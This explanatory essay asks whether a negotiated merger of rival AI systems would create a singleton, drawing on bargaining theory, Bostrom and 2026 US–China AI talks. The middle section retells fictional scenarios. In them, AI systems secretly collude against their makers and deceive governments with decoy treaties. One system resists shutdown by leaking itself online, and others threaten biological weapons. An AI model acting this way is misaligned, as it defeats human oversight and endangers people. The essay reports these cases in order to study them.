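# Would a negotiated merger of rival AI systems create a singleton that locks in values?

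## What a negotiated merger of AI systems would be

A negotiated merger of AI systems is a hypothetical way to end a contest over advanced AI. Two or more rivals, each with a powerful AI system, would agree either to replace those systems with a single successor or to build an additional system that enforces a bargain among them. The rivals might be states, companies or the AI systems themselves. No such merger has happened, and no government or company is known to have officially proposed one. The idea comes from blog essays and near-future scenarios, and it draws on an older theory of why states go to war.

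People who discuss a negotiated merger usually compare it with a worse alternative, a takeover, in which one power or AI system gains supremacy without its rivals' agreement. A takeover could produce a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, and whoever directed it might fix the values that everyone else lives under for a very long time. A merger should let the rivals avoid a fight, but it is much less clear that it would prevent a singleton, since a successful merger also replaces several agencies with one.

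### Why rivals fight when both would lose by it

Economists and computer scientists often describe what an agent wants with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it multiplies each outcome's number by the chance of that outcome, adds the results and picks the action with the highest total. A system whose utility function counts paperclips would take 50 paperclips for certain over a 40% chance of 100, because 40% of 100 is 40.

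War between two such agents looks like a mistake. Suppose they contest something worth 100, side A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 50 to A (60 minus 10) and 30 to side B (40 minus 10). These figures are the two sides' fallbacks, meaning what each expects to get without an agreement. Bargaining theorists call them disagreement points. The fallbacks add up to only 80, so any division of the 100 that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both sides better off than fighting.

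The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states still fail to find a division in that range. He considered three answers. A state may know things about its own strength or resolve that its rival doesn't, and it has an incentive to bluff about them. The prize may be hard to divide, though Fearon gave this less importance because states can usually compensate each other in some other way. And a state may be unable to commit itself to a division, because no higher authority can make it keep its promise later.

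The commitment problem is most severe when power is about to shift. Suppose the disputed thing yields 100 units a year for ten years, and a war in the first year would settle who gets all of it, with each side again losing 10 units by fighting. A expects 590 from war and B expects 390. Both would prefer a permanent 60–40 division, which would give them 600 and 400. But suppose also that A is growing stronger and from the second year on would win with a probability of 90%. A could then expect 800 from a war over the remaining 900 units, so it would concede B at most 100. Even with all of the first year's yield, B would get at most 200 from peace, while it expects 390 from fighting at once. B therefore attacks, although both sides have judged everything correctly and would prefer the 60–40 division. B can't rely on A's promise to keep to that division, because A will have no reason to honour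 it once it is stronger.

Advanced AI looks like a severe case of this problem. If a lead in AI research can turn into a military lead within months, a state that is slightly behind has reason to fear that it will never get better terms than today's.

### A merger in place of a treaty

In 2018 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described a way to avoid war that states cannot use but superintelligences, meaning AI systems far beyond human ability, might. In his example, humans have made an AI that wants to convert the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy have made one that wants thumbtacks, and the two expand until they meet. If they fought, either could lose outright, and both would have to divert resources from paperclips or thumbtacks to weapons. The winner might be so weakened that a third party could destroy it, and the loser might wreck everything within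 reach. They could sign an ordinary treaty and take half the universe each, but Alexander thought that superintelligences that trusted each other had a better option. If both accept that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning and the thumbtack AI 40%, both can rewrite their own programming into that of an agreed successor that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Writers who have taken up the idea call it a "values handshake".

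Alexander saw two advantages over dividing the universe. Some resources may suit paperclips better and others thumbtacks, and a single successor can put each to its best use without any trading. It can also meet a third party as one power. (How much of each thing gets made is a further matter, since a 60–40 mix of goals need not produce a 60–40 split of resources.)

He also argues that two superintelligences might both be able to predict who would win, which would make the war pointless. That is hard to reconcile with the 60–40 deal. If both know for certain that the paperclip AI would win, the thumbtack AI has no 40% claim. In the arithmetic above, it could extract at most the 10 units that the winner would lose in a war. A 60–40 bargain needs two parties who are uncertain about the outcome but agree on the odds. Alexander stipulates this, which assumes away Fearon's problem of private information.

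The proposal is interesting because it addresses the commitment problem. A treaty between A and B can fail because one of them grows stronger and breaks it. Once both systems have become a single successor that pursues both their goals, neither remains as a separate party that could grow stronger or gain by cheating.

But the parties still have to trust each other before the merger. Each side must verify that the successor pursues the combined objective they agreed on and has no hidden loyalty to the other side, and neither can safely switch itself off first. Alexander's superintelligences avoid both obstacles because they trust each other. With AI systems like today's, the first obstacle alone would probably prevent a deal. Developers describe the behaviour they want and train a large language model towards it, rather than writing a utility function into it. They have no reliable way to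 tell whether the model has adopted the intended goals or only learned to look as if it had.

### Fusion, joint enforcer and partition

Alexander's proposal is a **fusion**, in which one successor system, built to pursue a combined objective, replaces the rivals. The rivals' goals influence the successor's goals, but nothing else of the rivals survives.

Rival systems that are unwilling to disappear could together build a **joint enforcer**, another system whose job is to enforce the agreement between them. The original systems would carry on, each with its own goals. The enforcer would need the goal of upholding the treaty and enough power to do so, but it would not need to share the original systems' goals of making paperclips or thumbtacks.

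In a **partition**, the rivals divide territory or resources without creating a common agency above themselves. Each remains sovereign over its share, and the commitment problem remains because only the fear of war keeps any of them from trying to take more.

A joint enforcer differs from a partition in that it stands above the parties and can make them respect their bargain, even if that bargain only draws a line between them. Fusion also creates an agency with this power, and "merged order" here means the political order that results from either arrangement. Engineers use the phrase "model merging" for an unrelated technique, averaging the parameters of several neural networks to get one network.

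### Two written scenarios

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. Writers working with the group's team published a variation on it in 2026. Both are fiction, written to explore how events might go, and both lead to a jointly built AI called Consensus-1.

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the American company OpenBrain races ahead. Its system Agent-5 and the leading Chinese system, DeepCent-2, both have goals their makers never intended. DeepCent-2 recognises that Agent-5 is doing what it would do in the same position. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Each then persuades its own country's military that the other side is building terrible weapons, and an arms race follows. By 2029 both countries want to stop. As the centrepiece of the peace, the two AI systems propose replacing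 themselves with a "consensus" successor whose programmed aim is for America, China and everyone else to flourish. They design Consensus-1 and its hardware together, so that each can check the other's work. Under international monitoring, the United States replaces every chip that ran Agent-5, and China does the same for DeepCent-2.

Consensus-1 is a fusion of two AI systems that would rather compromise than fight each other. The humans misunderstand who the parties to this compromise are. Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both systems and has no rival.

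In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down, discovers that its system is untrustworthy and rebuilds it. The new system, Safer-4, does answer to a committee of American officials and technology executives. By then, human diplomats had already tried to reach an agreement. Late in 2027 they considered a pause, an international regulator and a joint research project pooling both countries' work, but agreed on nothing, because neither country wanted to be seen giving in and neither believed that technical checks could guarantee the other's honesty.

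The AI systems reach a deal in July 2028. Without its Chinese overseers' knowledge, DeepCent-2 tells Safer-4, in terms it could later deny, that it cares nothing for China and wants computing power and interesting research problems forever. Safer-4 and the United States are the stronger party, so Safer-4 gets the property rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 also offers to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few extra percent of those resources.

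Neither system trusts the other at all, so they design the enforcement with that in mind. They draft a decoy treaty for the public, generous to both countries, with an enforcement mechanism that secretly serves the real treaty as well. Consensus-1 will put the terms of that treaty above any later order and any attempt to retrain it. It will run on new chips that can run nothing else. The two countries replace their old chips on matching schedules, and they can start with the most important ones, so that either country would lose a lot by backing out even early on. They need not find every old chip, because once a large majority on both sides runs Consensus-1, a country that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat the Consensus-1 systems on its own side. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy, while Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House.

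Consensus-1 is a joint enforcer rather than a fusion, since it exists to police a division and Safer-4 keeps operating under its own name. But the distinction is less sharp than the definitions suggest, because an enforcer that runs on most of the world's advanced chips has taken over much of what made the original systems powerful.

The 2026 variation changes two assumptions. OpenBrain now has American competitors only a month behind it, and Agent-4, its untrustworthy system, does not accept being shut down. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Inside DeepCent, the copy and the local system, Deep-1, guard against betrayal by forming something like a corporate merger. They become a single organisation of several hundred thousand running copies of both systems, spread through all of DeepCent's work. When Washington and then Beijing shut Agent-4 down, it leaks itself onto the internet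 and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen of them turn down an American counter-offer that comes with inspections and start using Agent-4.

By December 2027, Agent-4 and its Chinese partner, now Deep-2, put their chances of seizing the world at only 10%. They approach Elara-3, the system the United States has come to rely on, which, unlike them, shares its makers' aims. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have access to conventional and biological weapons and say they will use them if they must, but they would prefer a settlement. The three systems agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of space and Agent-4 25%, while Elara-3 keeps Earth and holds the other 25% of space on behalf of the United States and its allies.

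Alexander's merger divides resources in proportion to each side's odds of victory, but this bargain does not. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose an all-out war, yet they get three quarters of space. They can demand this much because Elara-3 cares about the people a war would kill and, like the humans it represents, prefers a smaller certain share to a gamble on everything. Elara-3 would consider a war terrible even if it won. It has better values than its rivals and gets worse terms as a result, and the weapons behind the threat were aimed at people who had no seat in the negotiation.

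The enforcer is again a Consensus-1, which upholds two treaties, a public one on AI arms control and a private one on space. Only the highest levels of the American government know about the private treaty. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host countries about the arms-control treaty and leave out the rest.

Putting the enforcer in place takes most of a year, because factories must first produce enough chips that run only Consensus-1. Until then, the governments rely on crude measures that an inspector can check by eye. They shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining processors, and their intelligence agencies try to keep hidden computing below 5% of the total. Agent-4 and Deep-2 stay ready to resume their takeover plans if the treaty collapses. Even at the end of 2028, when Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, the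 three systems are only fairly sure that they have built the private agreement into its goals. In the story, the agreement holds, and the enforcer acts as an impartial referee for decades.

These stories are not separate pieces of evidence, since Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and the 2026 variation reuses its characters and its enforcer. They offer a worked example detailed enough for a critic to find the weak points. One is the step at which rival systems design a third system together and none of them hides anything from the others. Both scenarios need this step to succeed, though the 2026 one acknowledges that the designers could not be certain.

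### How far diplomacy is from this

Actual AI diplomacy between the United States and China is at the stage of arranging a hotline. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that the two governments had held a first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington that same week, the two sides agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round in November and open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to the Chinese account relayed in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

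Specialists who spoke to Voice of America for *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two governments might set up a way to notify each other of incidents, but did not foresee talks on technological cooperation or comprehensive rules for AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones are serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Promises are hardest to believe when such a shift in power is expected.

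In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 19 November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed, by Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), that no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. Neither government has explained how it would work or who would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the governments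 set 27 November for the next round of the dialogue.

In the scenarios, by contrast, each country lets the other help design the chips that run its most important systems, then replaces its old chips under inspection. AsiaOne reported that in the week of the Shenzhen meeting the United States tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, and that Bessent told CNBC American laboratories had to keep their lead. VOA reported that Trump said on the same trip that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. An unwritten understanding that nobody can verify does nothing to solve the commitment problem.

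None of this rules a merger out. In both scenarios human diplomacy makes no progress until AI systems do the bargaining, so the state of the talks in 2026 is evidence mainly about mergers that governments would have to negotiate themselves. It is not evidence about whether a merger would be desirable. If the rivals agreed on terms, built their successor or enforcer, and gave it the chips, the result would be one system that nobody could challenge, as it would be if one rival had conquered the others. It remains an open question whether agreement changes the outcome or only how it comes about.

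## Whether a merged order counts as a singleton

The term "singleton" is more than a decade older than the idea of a values handshake. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could effectively control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

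Bostrom's definition of a singleton doesn't depend on how the order came about. His examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. Some of his examples have no ruler. If every advanced culture came to accept the same values, those values and the people who held them would together count as an "agency" in his broad sense. So could a moral code whose followers favored one another, once it had enough followers to give everyone else a selfish reason to join. A singleton can therefore begin with a conquest, a vote or a slow convergence of opinion, and a merger could create one even if the rivals agreed to it.

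Nine years later, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defined a singleton by its ability to solve all major global coordination problems. In such a problem, as in an arms race, everyone would be better off if all held back, but nobody can safely hold back alone. This definition usually picks out the same orders as the earlier one. The two can differ over an agency that is supreme but has a very narrow job, which matters here because a joint enforcer could be such an agency.

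### Applying the definition

If every AI system that could compete for supremacy merges into one, the result meets the definition of a singleton almost automatically. The successor is a single agency with no remaining rivals, and it inherits whatever control the original systems had over weapons, factories and chips. This can change if people keep control of the successor. Suppose it obeys a council of two governments that can switch it off. The council is then the highest agency, and the order is a singleton only if the council can reach decisions and make both governments comply. If either government can block every decision and could rebuild its own system after a quarrel, the governments remain separate powers even though their AI systems have merged.

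A joint enforcer is harder to judge because the original systems keep pursuing their own goals. Bostrom wrote that a singleton need not be monolithic and could contain an enormous variety of independent agents, as a liberal democracy does. He also wrote that a machine singleton might confine itself to guaranteeing security and be almost undetectable in daily life. Consensus-1 is close to that description, since it polices a division of space between systems that otherwise act independently.

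A joint enforcer that guards its signatories' vital security is a singleton. It needs the power to prevent threats, since a signatory that could defeat it could also ignore it. It also has some control over major features of the world, because it holds a territorial settlement in place. The parties chose that settlement, and the enforcer may have no discretion over it, but Bostrom is willing to count a self-enforcing moral code as a singleton, and such a code has no discretion either.

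A partition is not a singleton, because the two agencies at the top threaten each other and neither controls the whole. It may still become one later without anyone agreeing to it. Bostrom describes a "second transition", in which several superintelligent powers already exist and a breakthrough gives one of them a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. Research might by then run thousands or millions of times faster than human research, so a lead of a few days could be enough.

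Only being too far apart to affect each other would remove this danger for the rivals. Bostrom allows that many singletons could exist in one universe if they were that far apart, and the expansion of the universe is slowly carrying distant galaxies out of one another's reach. Rivals who divided space between them could, in the very long run, each end up with their own singleton.

### Unification by treaty

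Bostrom discussed a joint enforcer in a few pages headed "Unification by treaty", four years before Alexander's essay. He imagines a world with several superintelligent powers, none of which has won. An agreement would let them avoid war, settle space at the best pace, and take the time to check new AI designs before building them. An agent that needs only a limited amount of resources would also prefer a guaranteed share to a struggle in which it might get nothing.

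Compliance is hard to verify. Inspectors cost money and may steal secrets, and each side will fear that the other has hidden something. Better technology might not help, because digital minds could design a weapon without leaving much physical trace. Reliable lie detection would make inspection easier, but Bostrom points out that a leader could order subordinates to cheat and to conceal the cheating even from him, then have his own memory of the order erased. States could respond by agreeing to regular tests of whether their officials intend to subvert any treaty, present or future, but this works only if the tests begin before anyone has had the chance to arrange a deception.

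Detection is also not enough when a cheat would gain so much that it would no longer care how its victim responded. For that case, Bostrom proposes an independent agency with enough police or military strength to enforce the treaty against its signatories. The signatories could trust the agency if they knew how to give it reliable goals and oversaw its design together. To enforce treaties on the vital security of rival states, Bostrom writes, the agency "would in effect need to constitute a singleton". He calls it a superintelligent Leviathan, after the sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's political theory.

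The reasoning is hard to fault, since an agency weaker than a signatory cannot force that signatory to comply. It applies only to treaties worth fighting over. A postal convention doesn't need a powerful enforcer, but a bargain between rival AI powers over how to divide the future is clearly worth fighting over.

Bostrom sees one difference from a singleton that emerges when AI first overtakes humanity. The builders of the treaty's enforcer might be superintelligent, which would greatly improve the odds that it serves everyone who had a say in its construction. On this account, agreement affects whom the singleton serves and how well its makers build it, but doesn't prevent one from forming.

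The parties might also fail to agree on terms. If two people can make a dollar by cooperating and each insists on sixty cents, they get nothing. AI systems may be able to make binding commitments and prove that they have done so, and the first to do this could commit to refusing anything below 99% of the gains. Others might prevent this by committing in advance to reject unfair offers. Bostrom hopes that a shared norm of fairness would settle the terms, and sees no clear reason why bargaining should long delay an agreement if the parties are ever going to reach one. If they never do, he expects some form of fighting, which either continues forever or ends in a singleton built around the winning coalition.

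Both a successful treaty and a decisive war therefore lead to the same kind of order, which fits Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. That trend is weak evidence on its own, since the number of sovereign states rose steeply in the twentieth century as empires broke up. He acknowledges that the technological evidence is mixed. Surveillance and lie detection could help a singleton form, while cryptography could make it harder to form one that relies on central control.

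### Cases at the edge

An enforcer might police one treaty and nothing else. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty whose signatories would agree not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, or let others in their jurisdiction work towards it. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would require monitoring of AI training runs that use more than 10²² arithmetic operations. It would ban any training above 10²⁴ operations, and further training of an already trained model above 10²³.

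Under MIRI's ban, states promise to limit what happens on their own territory, which does not create a singleton. A jointly built AI could instead enforce the same limits on every state, willing or not. Its task would be narrow, but it would need enormous power, because it would have to be able to defeat a nuclear-armed government determined to train a forbidden model. An AI that strong could probably also take over other government functions, such as collecting taxes, though its goals would keep it from trying.

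This enforcer is a singleton by the 2005 definition if an ability it will never use still counts as an ability. It is not one by the 2014 definition, because it would leave most coordination problems unsolved, including overfishing and conventional war. A practical test is whether the signatories can give the enforcer new treaties to uphold. If they can, they and the enforcer can together solve any problem they agree on, and the order meets both definitions. If the mandate is permanently fixed, the case remains borderline.

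If two of three rival powers merge, they don't form a singleton while the third can still threaten them. That may not be for long. If all three were equally strong, the merged pair would be twice as strong as the third and could probably pull further ahead. If the pair won, the singleton would have formed through consent between two powers and a takeover of the third. A singleton also doesn't require everyone to join. A merger that left out a hundred countries would still be one if they couldn't resist it even together.

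Whether an order with a right to secede is a singleton depends on what a member may do after leaving. If it may take its territory and build whatever weapons and AI systems it likes, the order can't prevent threats to its own supremacy and is not a singleton. If the enforcer still inspects the former member's chips, the order is still a singleton, and the former member has only gained self-government. Parties to a merger would have good reason to grant only this limited exit. Full exit brings back the commitment problem, because a member that expected to grow stronger could wait, leave and demand better terms.

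According to Bostrom, a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach. Colonies too far away for any contact make no difference, but colonies matter if the enforcer can't control them and their weapons could reach Earth. To stay supreme, a merged order would have to send part of itself with every expedition, because a message to a colony ten light years away takes ten years to arrive. Copies of the successor with identical goals might be enough, even though they could hardly consult each other. Bostrom's example of converging values implies that agents who want the same things can form a single agency without a central command.

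The hardest case is a partition that nobody can depart from because each side will always be able to destroy the other. It is not a singleton, although it resembles one in that no challenge to the settlement can succeed, and it might last as long. Bostrom includes a strong set of global norms with effective provisions for their own enforcement among his possible singletons. But in 2005 he required a self-enforcing moral code to be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour across world society, and a rule against crossing a border is not. Both sides could go on arming, and nothing in the arrangement would produce a joint response to a new danger. If a machine that neither side could defeat guarded the border, the arrangement would be a joint enforcer with a single treaty.

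### Unions held together by mutual restraint

The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks there is a third possibility besides one agency on top and several rivals with nothing above them. In *The Philadelphian system* (1995) he called it "negarchy" and placed it between anarchy and hierarchy. The Carnegie Council, in a review of his later book, defines anarchy as an absence of authoritative order and hierarchy as order established through subordination. In a negarchy, mutual restraints create much of the order.

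Deudney's historical example is the American Union from 1787 to 1861. He argues that it was neither a real state, because it had no monopoly of legitimate violence, nor a system of separate states, because its members lacked the autonomy. He cites Alexis de Tocqueville, who saw two almost independent governments and twenty-four small sovereign nations. Vetoes protected minorities, and James Madison described the states' equal votes in the Senate as a way to preserve their remaining sovereignty. Such a union is meant to protect people from despotism at home as well as from war. Deudney quotes John Locke's view that it is much worse to be at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 than of 100,000 separate men.

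A fusion could not be a union of this kind, because it has no separate members left to restrain each other, and a combined objective that weights both parties' goals gives neither party a veto.

A merged order might not be a singleton if the parties made their joint enforcer strong enough to help defeat a party that cheats but too weak to rule. Suppose party A has a strength of 60, party B has 40 and the enforcer has 30. If A attacks, B and the enforcer have a combined strength of 70 and can stop it. If the enforcer tries to seize power, A and B can oppose it with 100. None of the three can prevail alone, so there is no singleton.

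This balance is fragile. The enforcer could side with A and defeat B by 90 to 40, so B's safety still depends on the enforcer's goals. If A's strength grew from 60 to 75, B and the enforcer could no longer stop it. AI systems may improve quickly, so somebody would have to keep A from growing stronger. But an agency that can decide how strong every power may become controls a major feature of the world, and is close to becoming the singleton that the parties wanted to avoid.

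The parties could instead build a strong enforcer and restrain it with vetoes. It might stop treaty violations automatically but need every party's consent for anything else. The parties would then need a way to enforce their vetoes. The American states could fall back on their militias, but parties that had handed their chips to the enforcer would have only its programming to rely on, and could do nothing if that failed.

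The American Union also shows how mutual restraint can fail. John C. Calhoun held that the peoples of the states had kept their sovereignty, while Daniel Webster and other nationalists held that it lay with a national majority. The Civil War ended both the dispute and the system that *The Philadelphian system* describes. The historian James McPherson, quoted there, observed that Americans generally treated "United States" as a plural noun before 1861 and a singular one after 1865. This is only one case, and a union divided over slavery is not a fair test of every other. Deudney extended the idea in *Bounding Power*, which argues that security now requires a "mutually restraining world government" and that political liberty cannot survive without new types of global union.

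A world government with mutual restraints could still be a singleton. Bostrom counts a democratic world republic as one, and such a republic might have courts, vetoes and an opposition. However many checks there are on its decisions, a world government is the world's one highest agency if it can reliably overcome any part of itself, but not if a large part can still fight it, as the southern states fought the Union in 1861. So a merged order avoids being a singleton only if its members can still go to war with it, which leaves in place the danger they merged to end.

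### Whether the concept is too broad

Bostrom's term "singleton" covers a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a moral code. He groups them together because all singletons can solve global coordination problems, and an intelligent species with this ability may in the long run develop very differently from one without it. A singleton could prevent arms races and counter evolutionary pressures that would lead to a dystopia. It could also stop a race to colonise space from burning up the resources that everyone was racing for, which the economist Robin Hanson's model predicts would otherwise happen.

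Bostrom also warns that a single state might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or to take most of the world's resources. That state might then form a singleton of its own, but he observes that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. This is an argument for merging early in which the merged order is explicitly a singleton.

His answer to the objection that "singleton" is too broad is good enough here. "State" covers both Norway and North Korea, yet it is still useful to know whether a territory has one. If a merged order is a singleton, we can infer that it will have no arms race with an equal and that no outside power will be able to rescue anyone it mistreats, but not that it will mistreat anyone.

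The concept of a singleton is less useful when the "agency" has no centre. The wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, requires only that humanity "behave roughly like a coherent agent". A world of free and like-minded societies might meet that definition, but people who fear singletons because they don't want a master would have no reason to fear it. This problem matters little for AI mergers, because a successor or an enforcer would be a specific system running on identifiable chips.

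### Singleton, tyranny and permanence

The claims that a merged order would be a singleton, that it would be a tyranny and that it would last forever each need their own evidence, but they are easy to conflate. LessWrong's *Singleton*, an entry in the wiki of an online forum about rationality and AI, puts all three close together. It follows its definition with the statement that a singleton would provide strong stability, could restrict personal freedoms and would remove the choice between ruling systems.

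Whether an order is a tyranny depends on how its highest agency treats people and whether they have any say in what it does. Bostrom quotes the researcher Carl Shulman on a state that staffs its army, police and bureaucracy with copies of one loyal digital mind, replacing each copy after a short period of work so that its views don't have time to drift. Shulman thought a state could use this machinery to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or to create an appalling totalitarianism. The state would be equally powerful in both cases. Tyranny can also exist without a singleton, as it does in national dictatorships, and a partition could leave each half of the world under a tyrant. Under a tyrannical singleton, however, neighbouring states could no longer offer refuge or a better example.

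A singleton need not be permanent, even though it is by definition able to prevent any threat to itself. It can lose that ability through value drift or an unforeseen failure, or decline to use it, as when the citizens of a world republic vote to break it up. Bostrom wrote only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", depending on whether surveillance, mind control and other security technologies develop in a way that lets it suppress internal challengers. The parties to a merger would have a reason to make the result permanent, since each would worry that the other might rewrite the bargain later. The simplest protection is an enforcer that nobody can alter.

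## What each party keeps in a combined objective

The best reason to think a merger differs from a takeover, even if both end in a singleton, is that a merged system is supposed to pursue both parties' goals, whereas a conqueror can ignore the loser's. How much the weaker party keeps depends on how its goals enter the combined objective, and the most natural way of combining them can leave it with nothing.

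### An example with two resources

Suppose that A and B contest two resources. Resource 1 makes 3 units of what A wants or 1 unit of what B wants, and resource 2 makes 1 unit for A or 3 for B. Either party could make 4 units for itself if it controlled both. For simplicity, suppose also that a war would destroy nothing and the winner would take everything. If A has a 60% chance of winning, its fallback is 2.4 units (60% of 4) and B's is 1.6.

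The rivals could instead build a successor that maximises a weighted sum of their utility functions:

W = w·U_A + (1 − w)·U_B

Here U_A is the number of units A gets, U_B is the number B gets, and w is A's weight, a number between 0 and 1. In Alexander's 60–40 merger, each party's weight equals its chance of winning, so w is 0.6. Resource 1 adds 1.8 to W (0.6 × 3) if used for A but only 0.4 if used for B, so it goes to A. Resource 2 adds 0.6 if used for A and 1.2 if used for B, so it goes to B. Each party gets 3 units, more than either expects from war.

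The gain comes from putting each resource to its best use. B, the weaker party, gains more than A (1.4 units against 0.6), but A should still accept, because it gets 3 units instead of 2.4. On these numbers, a merger is clearly different from a takeover by A, which would leave B with nothing.

### Why a successor would add the goals up

A well-known argument for using a weighted sum rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The first condition is that each party and the merged system rank risky prospects as an expected-utility maximiser would. The second is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for every party, the merged system ranks it at least as high, and strictly higher if it is also better for someone. If both conditions hold, the merged system ranks prospects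 by a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, with fixed weights.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs little more than coin flips, and its main step also applies to the two resources. Suppose the successor can take one of two gambles. In the first, heads gives each party 3 units and tails gives both nothing. In the second, heads gives 3 units to A alone and tails gives 3 units to B alone. Each party has a 50% chance of 3 units either way, so neither cares which gamble the successor takes, and the successor must be indifferent too. If the outcome where nobody gets anything counts as zero, the value the successor places on each party having 3 units must therefore equal the sum of the values it places on A alone having 3 and on B alone having 3.

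Harsanyi meant the theorem as a defence of utilitarianism, but philosophers still argue about whether it is one. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that these utility numbers only describe choices between gambles, so their sum need not be a sum of well-being. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning that the numbers could fail to match. Rivals negotiating a merger don't need to settle this dispute, because they want to know what they will get, not whether the total is morally best.

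The theorem gives every party a positive weight in the combined objective, but the parties should care more that it sets no minimum for that weight and that a positive weight doesn't guarantee a positive share.

### When a weight buys nothing

Suppose A becomes stronger and would now win with a probability of 0.8. The fallbacks are 3.2 for A and 0.8 for B, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Resource 1 goes to A as before. Resource 2 now goes to A as well, because using it for A adds 0.8 to W, while using it for B adds 0.6 (0.2 × 3). The merger gives A 4 units and B none, as a takeover by A would, so B would do better to fight and keep its fallback of 0.8.

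The successor gives B's goal the agreed 20% weight, but that is never enough to outweigh A's goal. In this example the result changes abruptly at w = 0.75. Each party gets 3 units at any weight between 0.25 and 0.75, and A gets everything at any weight above 0.75, so if the agreed odds moved from 74% to 76%, B would go from 3 units to nothing.

A negotiated weight, such as B's 20%, also has no definite meaning unless the agreement fixes the units of each party's utility function. As Greaves notes, a utility function describes the same preferences if we multiply it by a positive constant or add a constant to it. If B counted its output in tenths of a unit, resource 1 would be worth 10 to it and resource 2 would be worth 30. With the same weights of 0.8 and 0.2, using resource 2 for B would add 6 to W, and B would get back its 3 units, measured on the old scale. If B counted in hundredths,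 it would get both resources.

### Bargaining from the fallbacks

In *The Bargaining Problem*, John Nash (1950) proposed choosing the bargain that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks. If either party gains nothing, the product is zero, so this solution never leaves one of them at its fallback when both could do better.

Nash derived the product from a few conditions on a reasonable bargain. No other bargain should be better for both parties. If their positions are alike, they should gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen should not change the bargain they settle on. Roth (1977) showed in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* that replacing the first condition with a requirement that both parties end up strictly better off than their fallbacks gives the same solution.

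The solution also doesn't depend on units, because measuring B's gains in tenths multiplies every product by ten, so the same bargain still has the largest product. In one of Nash's examples, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, but the two scales have no common unit, so the numbers don't show who gained more.

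When A's chance of winning is 0.6, the Nash solution gives 3 and 3, the same as the weighted sum. When it is 0.8, the two come apart. Suppose A gets resource 1 and B gets a fraction x of resource 2. Then A has 4 − x units and B has 3x, and the product of the gains is

(4 − x − 3.2) × (3x − 0.8)

This is largest when x is about 0.53. A gets about 3.47 units and B gets 1.6, twice its fallback.

The agreement could also guarantee B its fallback and otherwise maximise the weighted sum. B would then get 0.8 units for certain, and A would keep all the gains from avoiding the war.

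| Arrangement when A would win with probability 0.8 | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| War (average result) | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Takeover by A | 4 | 0 |
| Weighted sum with w = 0.8 | 4 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, with B's fallback guaranteed | 3.73 | 0.8 |
| Nash solution | 3.47 | 1.6 |

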